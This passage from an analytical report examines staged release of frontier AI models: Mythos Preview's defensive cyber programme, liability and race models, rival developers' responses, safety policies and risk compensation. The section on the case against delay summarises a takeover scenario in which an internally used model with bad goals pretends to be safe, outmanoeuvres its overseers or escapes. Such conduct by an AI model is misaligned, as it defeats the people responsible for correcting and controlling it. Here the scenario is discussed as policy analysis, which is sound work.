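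The attacker in the game also wants only to do damage and pays nothing to attack, so the game exaggerates the harm from criminals who need to make money. But it understates harm by letting the defender see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can do. Both simplifications seem less serious than the assumption that attackers have no access to the new capability until the window closes, because a leak or a rival's model would end the head start early.

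### Why an attacker might hurry

The attacker in *The Oracle's Gambit* makes one attempt a week whatever the defender does, but a real attacker who expects a flaw to disappear might work faster. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, and the attacker needs only one flaw for a breach. A policymaker chooses how long the bank has the AI model before the attacker does, and how much liability to impose for the harm.

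Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability, even though full liability would make the bank weigh all the harm against the cost of preventing it. As an invented example, suppose a breach does $10 million of harm, and the bank can spend an extra $1 million on finding and repairing flaws. If it does, the attacker speeds up, because the bank may already have repaired a flaw by the time the attacker finds it.

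| Bank's extra spending | Attacker's pace | Chance of a breach | Expected harm plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Slow | 30% | $3.0m |
| $1m | Slow | 15% | $2.5m |
| None | Fast | 38% | $3.8m |
| $1m | Fast | 22% | $3.2m |

A bank that pays for all the harm will spend the $1 million, because that lowers its costs whether the attacker works slowly or quickly. The attacker then hurries, and the total of expected harm and spending is $3.2 million. A bank that pays for half the harm would save at most $800,000 by spending $1 million, so it doesn't. The attacker stays slow, and the total is $3 million. Full liability therefore reduces the expected harm by $800,000 at a cost of $1 million.

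When the bank has a head start, an attacker who doesn't have the model yet gains little by hurrying, so more of the bank's spending reduces the chance of a breach. If the attacker could not speed up at all, the total in the example would be $2.5 million, and full liability would be best. Gans finds that a longer head start never lowers the best level of liability, and that a long enough one makes full liability best when the bank starts with little exposure. But everyone else has to wait for the model during the head start. If wider access is valuable enough, a shorter head start with partial liability, or even immediate release, may be better.

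Gans also finds that when attackers and defenders both get better at searching, staged access becomes the best policy in more circumstances, though the window doesn't necessarily get longer. These results hold for a bank with small initial exposure, which may not describe much of the software in use in April 2026.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. The twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, were mostly large American technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants free use of the model worth up to $100 million, and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. It reasoned that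 other developers would soon have similar models and might not release them safely.

Some of the first flaws Mythos Preview found were very old, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox that an early version of the model had found. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes, according to a Mozilla post quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026).

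By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where repair was much slower than discovery:

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic had checked | 1,752 |
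| Checkers had confirmed at that severity | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers about | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched only 14 percent of the serious flaws they knew about. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thinks it missed some of the patches. But several maintainers said they were short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

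*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this kind of congestion as a queue. New flaws keep arriving, defenders have limited capacity to repair them, and each unpatched flaw attracts more attackers the longer it waits. If attackers multiply faster than defenders can find flaws, or faster than they can patch them, the expected number of exploits grows without limit. A better search tool therefore does little good for a volunteer who already has more reports than they can handle, but a company with spare engineers may be limited by how fast it finds flaws.

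Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced tools, compared with the roughly 200 the programme had reached.

### What early access changed

The best evidence on the programme's effects comes from public records of software flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared 13 firms that had early access (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. From October 2025 to September 2026, the firms with access increased their disclosures by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29.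 Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more.

These flaws seem to be new discoveries. The number credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month, and the median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. The delays would have been longer if the firms had been publishing a backlog of old reports.

The Chinese firms are smaller and follow different disclosure rules, so Mosk also made a comparison with 26 large firms from other countries. Relative to these firms, disclosures rose by only about 40 percent. That comparison ends in May because some of the 26 firms may have joined the programme in June. The estimates against Chinese firms were also much lower in the first two months of access, at roughly 27 and 68 percent, so the shorter period probably explains most of the difference between the two comparisons.

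More disclosures could have slowed repairs or given attackers ideas. Mosk found no sign that software makers took longer to fix the flaws that outsiders reported through one large disclosure programme. But the data cover only flaws that have been fixed and published, so they would not show a backlog of unrepaired ones. Glasswing partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws when the 13 firms together were publishing roughly 470 extra a month.

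The share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. This drop does not show that staged access succeeded, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of the firms' flaws from each month's publications within three months, both before and after the launch. The share fell because the firms were publishing many more flaws that attackers were not using.

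Publishing the extra flaws does not appear to have helped attackers much, and there is no evidence yet that early access prevented attacks. Mosk's figures rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Before April, attackers had probably already developed many of the exploits they used in those six months, so any preventive effect could take longer to appear.

Independent researchers, who search other companies' software for flaws, often for a reward, also responded to the launch, although they had no access to Mythos Preview. Mosk estimates that those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there afterward, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were no less active overall. Few people would have predicted this shift from the model's test scores. Part of the decline at the Glasswing firms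 may have begun before April, but the pattern suggests that some of the benefit spread to software whose makers had no early access.

Excluding these firms provides a convenient comparison group, but it also weakens the programme. Attackers build networks of infected devices from routers made by Chinese companies such as Tenda and TOTOLINK. They can use those networks against victims anywhere, so leaving flaws in Chinese routers unfixed also endangers organisations that Anthropic wants to protect.

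### How long attackers stayed behind

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. A week later, the UK's AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview at cyberattacks. It was the second model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 was already generally available when AISI reported its results (Willison, 2026).

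Defenders still had some head start after that. On ExploitBench, a test of writing working exploits, Mosk reports a score of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also restricts high-risk cyber uses in the public version of GPT-5.5 and gives vetted professionals a less restricted one. An attacker in May therefore had something better than Opus 4.6 but worse than unrestricted access to Mythos Preview. *The Oracle's Gambit* leaves out this intermediate case.

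On 9 June, nine weeks after the launch, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Only a week earlier, it had said that it had not yet developed safeguards that were both strong and precise enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, wrote more scornfully that Anthropic had added some guardrails to a supposedly dangerous model and "pushed it out the door".

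However, Anthropic had not released the capability it was worried about. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8. If these restrictions hold, the public gets most of the model while the head start in cybersecurity continues. The restrictions are crude and also turn away defenders. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals who qualify, so staged access has become permanent, with no date for full public access.

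Open-weight models limit how long defenders can keep a head start, and the developer of a closed model can't control that limit. The recommended window of 168 days is about five and a half months, in the middle of the 4-to-7-month lag that AISI measured for open-weight models. If the window had opened on 7 April, it would have closed on 22 September. The lag would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November. An equivalent released in early August would have given attackers the capability for the last six weeks of the window. If it came in early November instead, Anthropic's own release would have ended the head start six weeks sooner than necessary.

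The lag may differ for a jump as large as Mythos Preview. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that in June AISI's Andrew Strait suggested a lag of five to seven months. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored only 21.4 on ExploitBench. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

The window a developer chooses is therefore the longest head start defenders can get. The head start ends sooner if someone else releases an equivalent model without effective safeguards. After that, withholding the developer's model still has drawbacks but protects very little. Even a short head start has some value, but by the figures in *The Oracle's Gambit*, a patch released on the first day takes nine weeks to reach everyone.

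### The case against delay

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* objects more broadly. It tentatively recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use of the model. Anthropic had been using a version of Mythos internally since 24 February, and the post argues that it would probably have been better to release it soon after training.

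The worry is that an AI system with goals no human chose, or a small group of people who control an AI system, could take over. In this scenario, a company uses its unreleased model to automate AI research and build a more capable successor. If the first model has bad goals, it can pass them on. Eventually the company has a system that could take over once released. The company's safety tests are supposed to stop the release, but the author thinks it will probably be too late by then, because the system might pretend to be safe, outmanoeuvre the people trying to restrain it, or escape. Competitive pressure would favour releasing it anyway. The time to intervene is when the company starts using the earlier model for research, and delaying public release doesn't affect that use.

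On this view, delay also has drawbacks. The public and most of the government find out late what AI can do, fewer people have access to the most powerful systems, and outside safety researchers have weaker models to study. According to this argument, limited programmes such as Glasswing miss most of the benefits of a public release.

Commenters on the post wanted more attention to internal use. One concluded that companies should delay development and internal deployment, and another guessed that internal models posed a much greater risk of takeover than public ones. Neither commenter defended delaying public release alone.

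The case for delay has to rest on misuse. The author concedes that once models pose a real risk of catastrophe, delay probably reduces misuse over the following weeks or months, but does not think Mythos poses such a risk. The effect over one to five years is unclear, because defenders and the public learn from gradual releases, and a long delay followed by a sudden jump could leave them less prepared. The author suspects that delay makes misuse worse in the long run.

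Much of the disagreement with *The Oracle's Gambit* is therefore about how heavily to penalize delay. The game gives the developer a penalty of 0.05 for each week of delay and includes no other harm from waiting. If waiting also leaves society less prepared for more dangerous systems, the penalty should be higher and the best window shorter. Gans's model allows for this through the value of wider access. But neither model includes what a company does internally with an AI system it hasn't released, so neither can be used to test the post's main claim. Someone worried about attacks on hospitals this winter and someone worried about takeover could agree on all the evidence from Glasswing and still choose different windows.

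Fable 5 suggests a partial compromise, in which a company could release the general model early and keep only the dangerous capability for chosen defenders. Most of the benefits the post describes come from people seeing and using a highly capable model, and few require it to write exploits for strangers. The compromise would do nothing about internal use, and it works only if the blocks on the dangerous capability are hard to get around.

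The author suggests that the biggest drawback of public release is that it speeds up AI research elsewhere. Competitors can use a public model to do their research or train their own models on its answers, so more capable systems arrive sooner and the leader's advantage shrinks. If open-weight developers learn partly from the answers of public models, keeping a model private may also lengthen the open-weight lag and give defenders more time than AISI's figures suggest.

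## How one developer's release changes what its competitors do

Rivals can train on a public model's answers, but they may also respond to its release by hurrying, by copying its safeguards, or by carrying on as planned. An assessor has to estimate four effects separately, because they can have opposite signs:

- Replacement: a rival would soon have released a similar model anyway, so the release only changes when people get it.
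- Acceleration: rivals bring their own models forward, perhaps by spending less time on safety.
- Information: rivals learn that something is possible, or how to do it.
- Standard-setting: rivals adopt the developer's safety practices, whether strict or lax.

### Three months of harm and benefit

Suppose a rival will release an equal model in three months whatever the developer does. If the developer releases today, its direct contribution is three months of harm and benefit. As an invented example, suppose such a model causes $10 million of harm and $30 million of benefit a month, and a second one adds nothing to either. After nine months the rival will release a stronger model, which raises the totals to $40 million of harm and $60 million of benefit a month.

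| What happens | Harm over the year | Benefit over the year |
|---|---|---|
| The developer withholds its model | $180m | $360m |
| It releases, and the rival keeps to its schedule | $210m | $450m |
| It releases, and the rival's stronger model comes a month early | $240m | $480m |

The release adds $30 million of harm and $90 million of benefit if the rival keeps to its schedule, and another $30 million of each if the rival hurries. A developer that counts only the three months would miss the effect of the rival hurrying, and would put the benefits at three times the harms instead of twice.

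If the rival releases its first model in month 2 instead of month 3, nothing in the table changes, because people already have an equal model. The earlier release would matter if the rival saved that month by cutting its safety testing. If its model then caused an extra $4 million of harm a month, that would add $24 million by month 8.

Acceleration matters more over longer periods. If every later model also comes early, then roughly:

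> extra harm = months of acceleration × (monthly harm at the end of the period − monthly harm at the start)

In the table this is 1 × ($40 million − $10 million), or $30 million. If the models at the end of a longer period caused $100 million of harm a month, the same one-month acceleration would add about $90 million of harm, three times the direct contribution.

A release doesn't always speed rivals up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, mention older models of research races in which firms that fall behind become discouraged. When a rival's release does follow, as with the open-weight models that came after gpt-oss, the release dates alone cannot show whether the rival hurried.

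### What rivals learn and copy

Developers hold back some evidence about safety because they worry it could help rivals. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Without seeing the redacted evidence, outsiders cannot tell how much it would have helped a rival or fully check METR's conclusions.

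Safety practices can spread too. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have done so. The timing suggests that Anthropic had some influence, but some of these companies might have written a framework anyway, just as a competitor might release a dangerous model even if another developer withheld its own.

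Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. Amodei calls the general strategy a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which leads others to race as well. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place. If he is right, the benefit of setting a standard doesn't justify the acceleration that comes with being first.

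### A race between safety and performance

Economists and political scientists have built formal models of the pressure on rivals to cut corners. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

> performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β
>
> safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

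A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, while α and β measure how quickly the results grow with spending. The important parameter is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Safety is expressed as odds, so a value of 9 means a 90 percent chance that this developer doesn't cause a disaster.

In the model Jensen and colleagues use, a developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and a disaster harms everyone. The researchers use a computer to search for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice.

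Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2. A developer that doubles both its budgets raises its performance by 41 percent, but its safety falls from 9 to about 6.4, which lowers its chance of avoiding disaster from 90 percent to 86 percent. Its safety would stay the same if θ were 1 and rise if θ were below 1. The same pattern holds in the equilibrium for identical developers. More expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. So in this model, whether slowing everyone down makes them safer depends on the values of these parameters.

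### When helping the careful developer backfires

The same model can show what happens if a careful developer gains an advantage. Jensen and colleagues represent this advantage as cheaper compute for one developer. A successful release that brings in money for compute would have a similar effect.

Helping the careful developer also puts its rival under pressure. The rival may cut its spending on safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for that. Helping the less careful one relieves the pressure on it, and the careful developer won't sacrifice much safety in response. These invented figures show how the two effects can combine when either developer could cause a disaster:

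| Who gets help | Careful developer avoids disaster | Rival avoids disaster | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Careful developer | 96% | 87% | 83.5% |
| Rival | 94.5% | 92% | 86.9% |

The conditions for this result depend on why one developer is more careful. Jensen and colleagues find that if the more careful developer expects to lose more from a disaster, and either developer could cause one, helping it is worse than helping its rival when θ is low. When θ is higher, which is worse depends on the other parameters, such as the price of compute.

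A developer may instead be careful because it thinks safety is harder to achieve. In that case, helping it is reliably better than helping its rival only if the rival thinks safety is far easier, and only if no one but the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues conclude that helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often lowers safety.

A developer with a large enough advantage, such as compute so cheap that nobody else can compete, can win and still be safe. This assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If a more capable system is worth more, the developer has a reason to keep spending on performance even after its rivals have dropped out.

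Jensen and colleagues describe these findings as patterns across many numerical tests, not mathematical proofs. In their model, a fixed set of developers all choose at once, so none can join the race later or react to another's release. A developer that cared only about safety would behave differently. The model therefore can't show that any particular company has made matters worse, but it is a good reason not to assume that a careful company's lead makes the race safer.

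### More firms and more speed

The number of competitors also affects the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Artificial general intelligence then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

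The result assumes that being first is worth a great deal and that a catastrophe harms every firm, including those that stayed out. It also assumes that the industry's total resources are fixed, so it doesn't cover a new firm that brings its own money and staff. An open-weight release could increase the number of firms by making entry cheaper, although the model doesn't include releases.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. In a hypothetical example, four equal firms compete for a prize worth $100 billion, with a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost each firm the equivalent of $400 billion. Even the winner's expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400, or −$50 billion, so every firm would prefer that none of them reached artificial general intelligence.

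But a firm that drops out expects to lose $120 billion from a catastrophe that another firm might cause. If it stays in, it has a one-in-four chance of winning and expects to lose $102.5 billion, so it stays. This calculation holds the other firms' behavior fixed. If dropping out lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than about 4.4 percentage points, because the others slowed down or because there was one fewer competitor, the firm would do better to drop out.

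Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. When there are few competitors, extra resources may improve safety because firms can spend more on both speed and safety (UChicago Harris, 2026). A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry.

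In the same account, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors don't have to move as fast to keep up. They slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off.

### Watching a rival's speed

Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues decide only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed. Safety research advances at a constant fraction *g* of top speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

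If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they hold back without any agreement, and in between either outcome is possible. In the simplest version, the yearly risk stays the same however far capabilities run ahead of safety, and two equal firms prefer pacing to racing only when:

> yearly risk of disaster > (1 − *g*) × growth in profits when both race

Suppose each firm's profits grow by 20 percent a year when both race, and safety research moves at half of top speed. Slowing to match safety research then halves growth to 10 percent. The firms prefer to race together unless the risk of disaster exceeds roughly 10 percent a year. They accept so large a risk because they count only the loss of their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the harm to others would hold back more readily.

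Restraint works in this model because each firm can see when the other speeds up and can respond. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, restraint is harder to sustain because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. A long private period before release, as in staged access, therefore weakens restraint unless the developer announces what it has, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

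### OpenAI's clause on a rival's release

Two companies have written this kind of reasoning into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case in which another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. "We may adjust our requirements", the company wrote in April 2025, but it set four conditions:

1. OpenAI first confirms rigorously that the risk landscape has really changed.
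2. It acknowledges the adjustment in public.
3. It determines that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It still keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The third condition is a marginal test, which takes as its baseline a world that already contains the rival's dangerous system. The fourth would stop two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. But a company without the clause could still lead both to weaken their safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 on some scale and that company's scored 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still meet the fourth condition. Only the third condition would then limit the reduction, and it depends on OpenAI's own estimate of overall risk.

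### Anthropic's rules for marginal risk

Anthropic's original policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, from 2024, also allowed this if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards that it might relax if rivals did not match them, but under version 3.0, released in February 2026, it starts from weaker safeguards and commits to stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead.

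Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) describes a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to the policy, this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

This rationale predicts that rivals won't slow down, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts that they will if the commitment is credible. There is little evidence for either prediction, because no leading developer has paused long enough for anyone to see how the others respond.

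Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that estimates the absolute risk from each threat after safeguards. It promises to say so when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from everyone's systems combined. When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the report must also cover four things:

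- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. These rules address part of the ratchet problem, since a series of small increases can no longer hide a high total risk, but they don't limit that total.

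Anthropic describes marginal analysis as taking into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This assumes that Anthropic can't affect those risks, but some may be avoidable if rivals respond to what it does.

### Three scenarios with competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. In the appendix, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research.

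| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while the lead lasts |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
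| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out what may be the most dangerous case, in which several companies are equally advanced and at least one is careless. The appendix doesn't require a delay in that case, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. The appendix also doesn't require a delay when information is poor, since the first two commitments apply only when the evidence is clear or strong.

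The second commitment could help sustain a safe industry but could not create one. If every developer promised to be safe once all the others were, they could keep that promise either by all being safe or by all waiting for one another.

The scenarios became more than hypothetical on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated AI research, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The threshold can be met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration is likely. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

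Anthropic does not appear to have said which scenario, if any, applies. It told investors it was still evaluating the implications. The first scenario would be hard to establish because OpenAI so soon followed Mythos Preview with a model of similar cyber capabilities. The second would require strong evidence about the safety of every relevant competitor. It is also unclear whether expected progress counts as "imminently" developing a highly capable model.

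It is also unclear whether any risk report has yet relied on marginal risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. A developer that judges the absolute risk to be low doesn't need a marginal argument, so that section of the August report probably didn't depend on one. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold in July. The rules for dangerous models may therefore take effect too late if the company is slow to recognise that it has crossed a threshold.

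### The argument over the promise to pause

Version 3.0 also dropped language implying that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. The post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders saw this as a broken commitment and some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless. It asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't keep.

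Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative too. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits to high risk would provoke less reaction than a pause or a visibly broken promise. A developer whose policies others copy can lower standards as well as raise them. Other companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without becoming more open in return.

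Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says that sufficient regulation looks unlikely and the highest level of security against model theft isn't currently possible. Williams and Freund reply that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They also want Anthropic to make more commitments that don't depend on what rivals do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

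Williams and Freund nevertheless came to a more positive view. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have used its escape clause to go ahead, which would have given it a reason to argue its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do, together with the new reports, to a promise they never expected it to keep. They add that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

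The escape clause also weakens the strategic argument for the old promise. A commitment to go slowly influences rivals only if they believe it, and a rival who read the footnote knew that Anthropic might not pause. Anthropic may therefore have lost little influence over such rivals with version 3.0. The change could still have affected politicians and the public, many of whom apparently thought the promise was binding.

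### An agreement to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies proposed a different approach in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and said that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier", including both technology and methods of oversight. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number of signatories later reached 1,171.

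The statement asks for the means to slow down, not for an immediate pause. In the four-firm example, no firm gains by stopping alone, but all of them would gain if everyone stopped. An agreement makes each firm's restraint depend on the others', so the firms need a way to check on each other. Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden capabilities suggests that tools for monitoring internal models would matter most.

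In September, Amodei called for a slower pace of improvement so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The same weekend, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Endorsing a slower pace commits a company to very little, because it can still wait for the others to move first.

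Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown could protect a leader's position, so Anthropic's support for one is weak evidence that it is acting in the public interest. But the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues shows that firms can want common rules for selfish reasons and still be right that the rules would make everyone safer.

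Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's October filing for its share sale that it would not pace the frontier on its own. In late November, Anthropic took two limited steps alone. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference between the 14-day wait and the 60-to-90-day wait roughly indicates how much more delay Anthropic will accept when its rivals have to wait too.

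## How users respond to safer and more capable systems

Users can also change what happens after a release. When a system becomes safer, people may use it more often, use it for riskier tasks, or check it less. Economists call this risk compensation. In the simplest case:

> expected harm = amount of use × risk per use

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft 1,000 prescriptions a month, and 2 percent contain a harmful error. An update then halves the error rate. These invented figures show how the result depends on use:

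| Drafts a month after the update | Harmful errors (20 before) | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | None |
| 1,500 | 15 | Partial |
| 2,000 | 20 | Full |
| 3,000 | 30 | More than full |

The update halves the risk per draft in every row, which is what an isolated assessment would report. But total harm falls only if use less than doubles.

The extra use also has benefits, so more harm doesn't necessarily leave people worse off overall. If each draft saves $20 of staff time and each error costs $500, the net benefit rises from $10,000 a month to $45,000 in the last row. But the hospital saves the time while patients suffer the errors, so the net benefit can rise even if patients are worse off.

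### Seat belts and careless driving

The best-known claim of a full offset is about cars. Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without legally required safety devices. Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, concluded that drivers' responses and other offsetting effects had cancelled nearly all of this benefit. The figures suggested that the devices had saved some people inside cars but that pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents had increased, as one would expect if drivers felt safer and took more risks. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found some offset, but it was much smaller than the devices' direct benefit.

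Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, tested whether seat belts make drivers careless. Belts don't protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so if belts do make drivers careless, deaths among these groups should rise as more drivers wear them.

People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison of belt use and deaths makes belts look harmful. Cohen and Einav therefore used only the changes in belt use caused by new seat belt laws, which nearly every state adopted between 1984 and 1997. They found that belts reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. Some earlier studies had found risk compensation, but the effect was no longer significant when Cohen and Einav repeated parts of that work with their correction.

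They estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the government's estimate of 5,536. Careless driving could explain part of the gap, since it endangers people inside cars too, but then deaths outside cars should also have risen. The test could have missed a small rise, but about 5,000 people outside cars died each year, so an undetected 5 percent increase would mean 250 more deaths, far fewer than the lives saved. Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the original estimates for people inside cars and extended the data by 22 years.

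### How closely people check AI agents

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the argument to AI, warning that safety features can lead operators to behave more riskily. For example, they could check the system's work less. When an AI agent takes actions such as running code, the risk per use depends on how often it makes mistakes and how often someone catches them.

There is little evidence from real use, and the most detailed comes from one company. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, and their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The staff may have trusted the agent more, or it may have needed less help.

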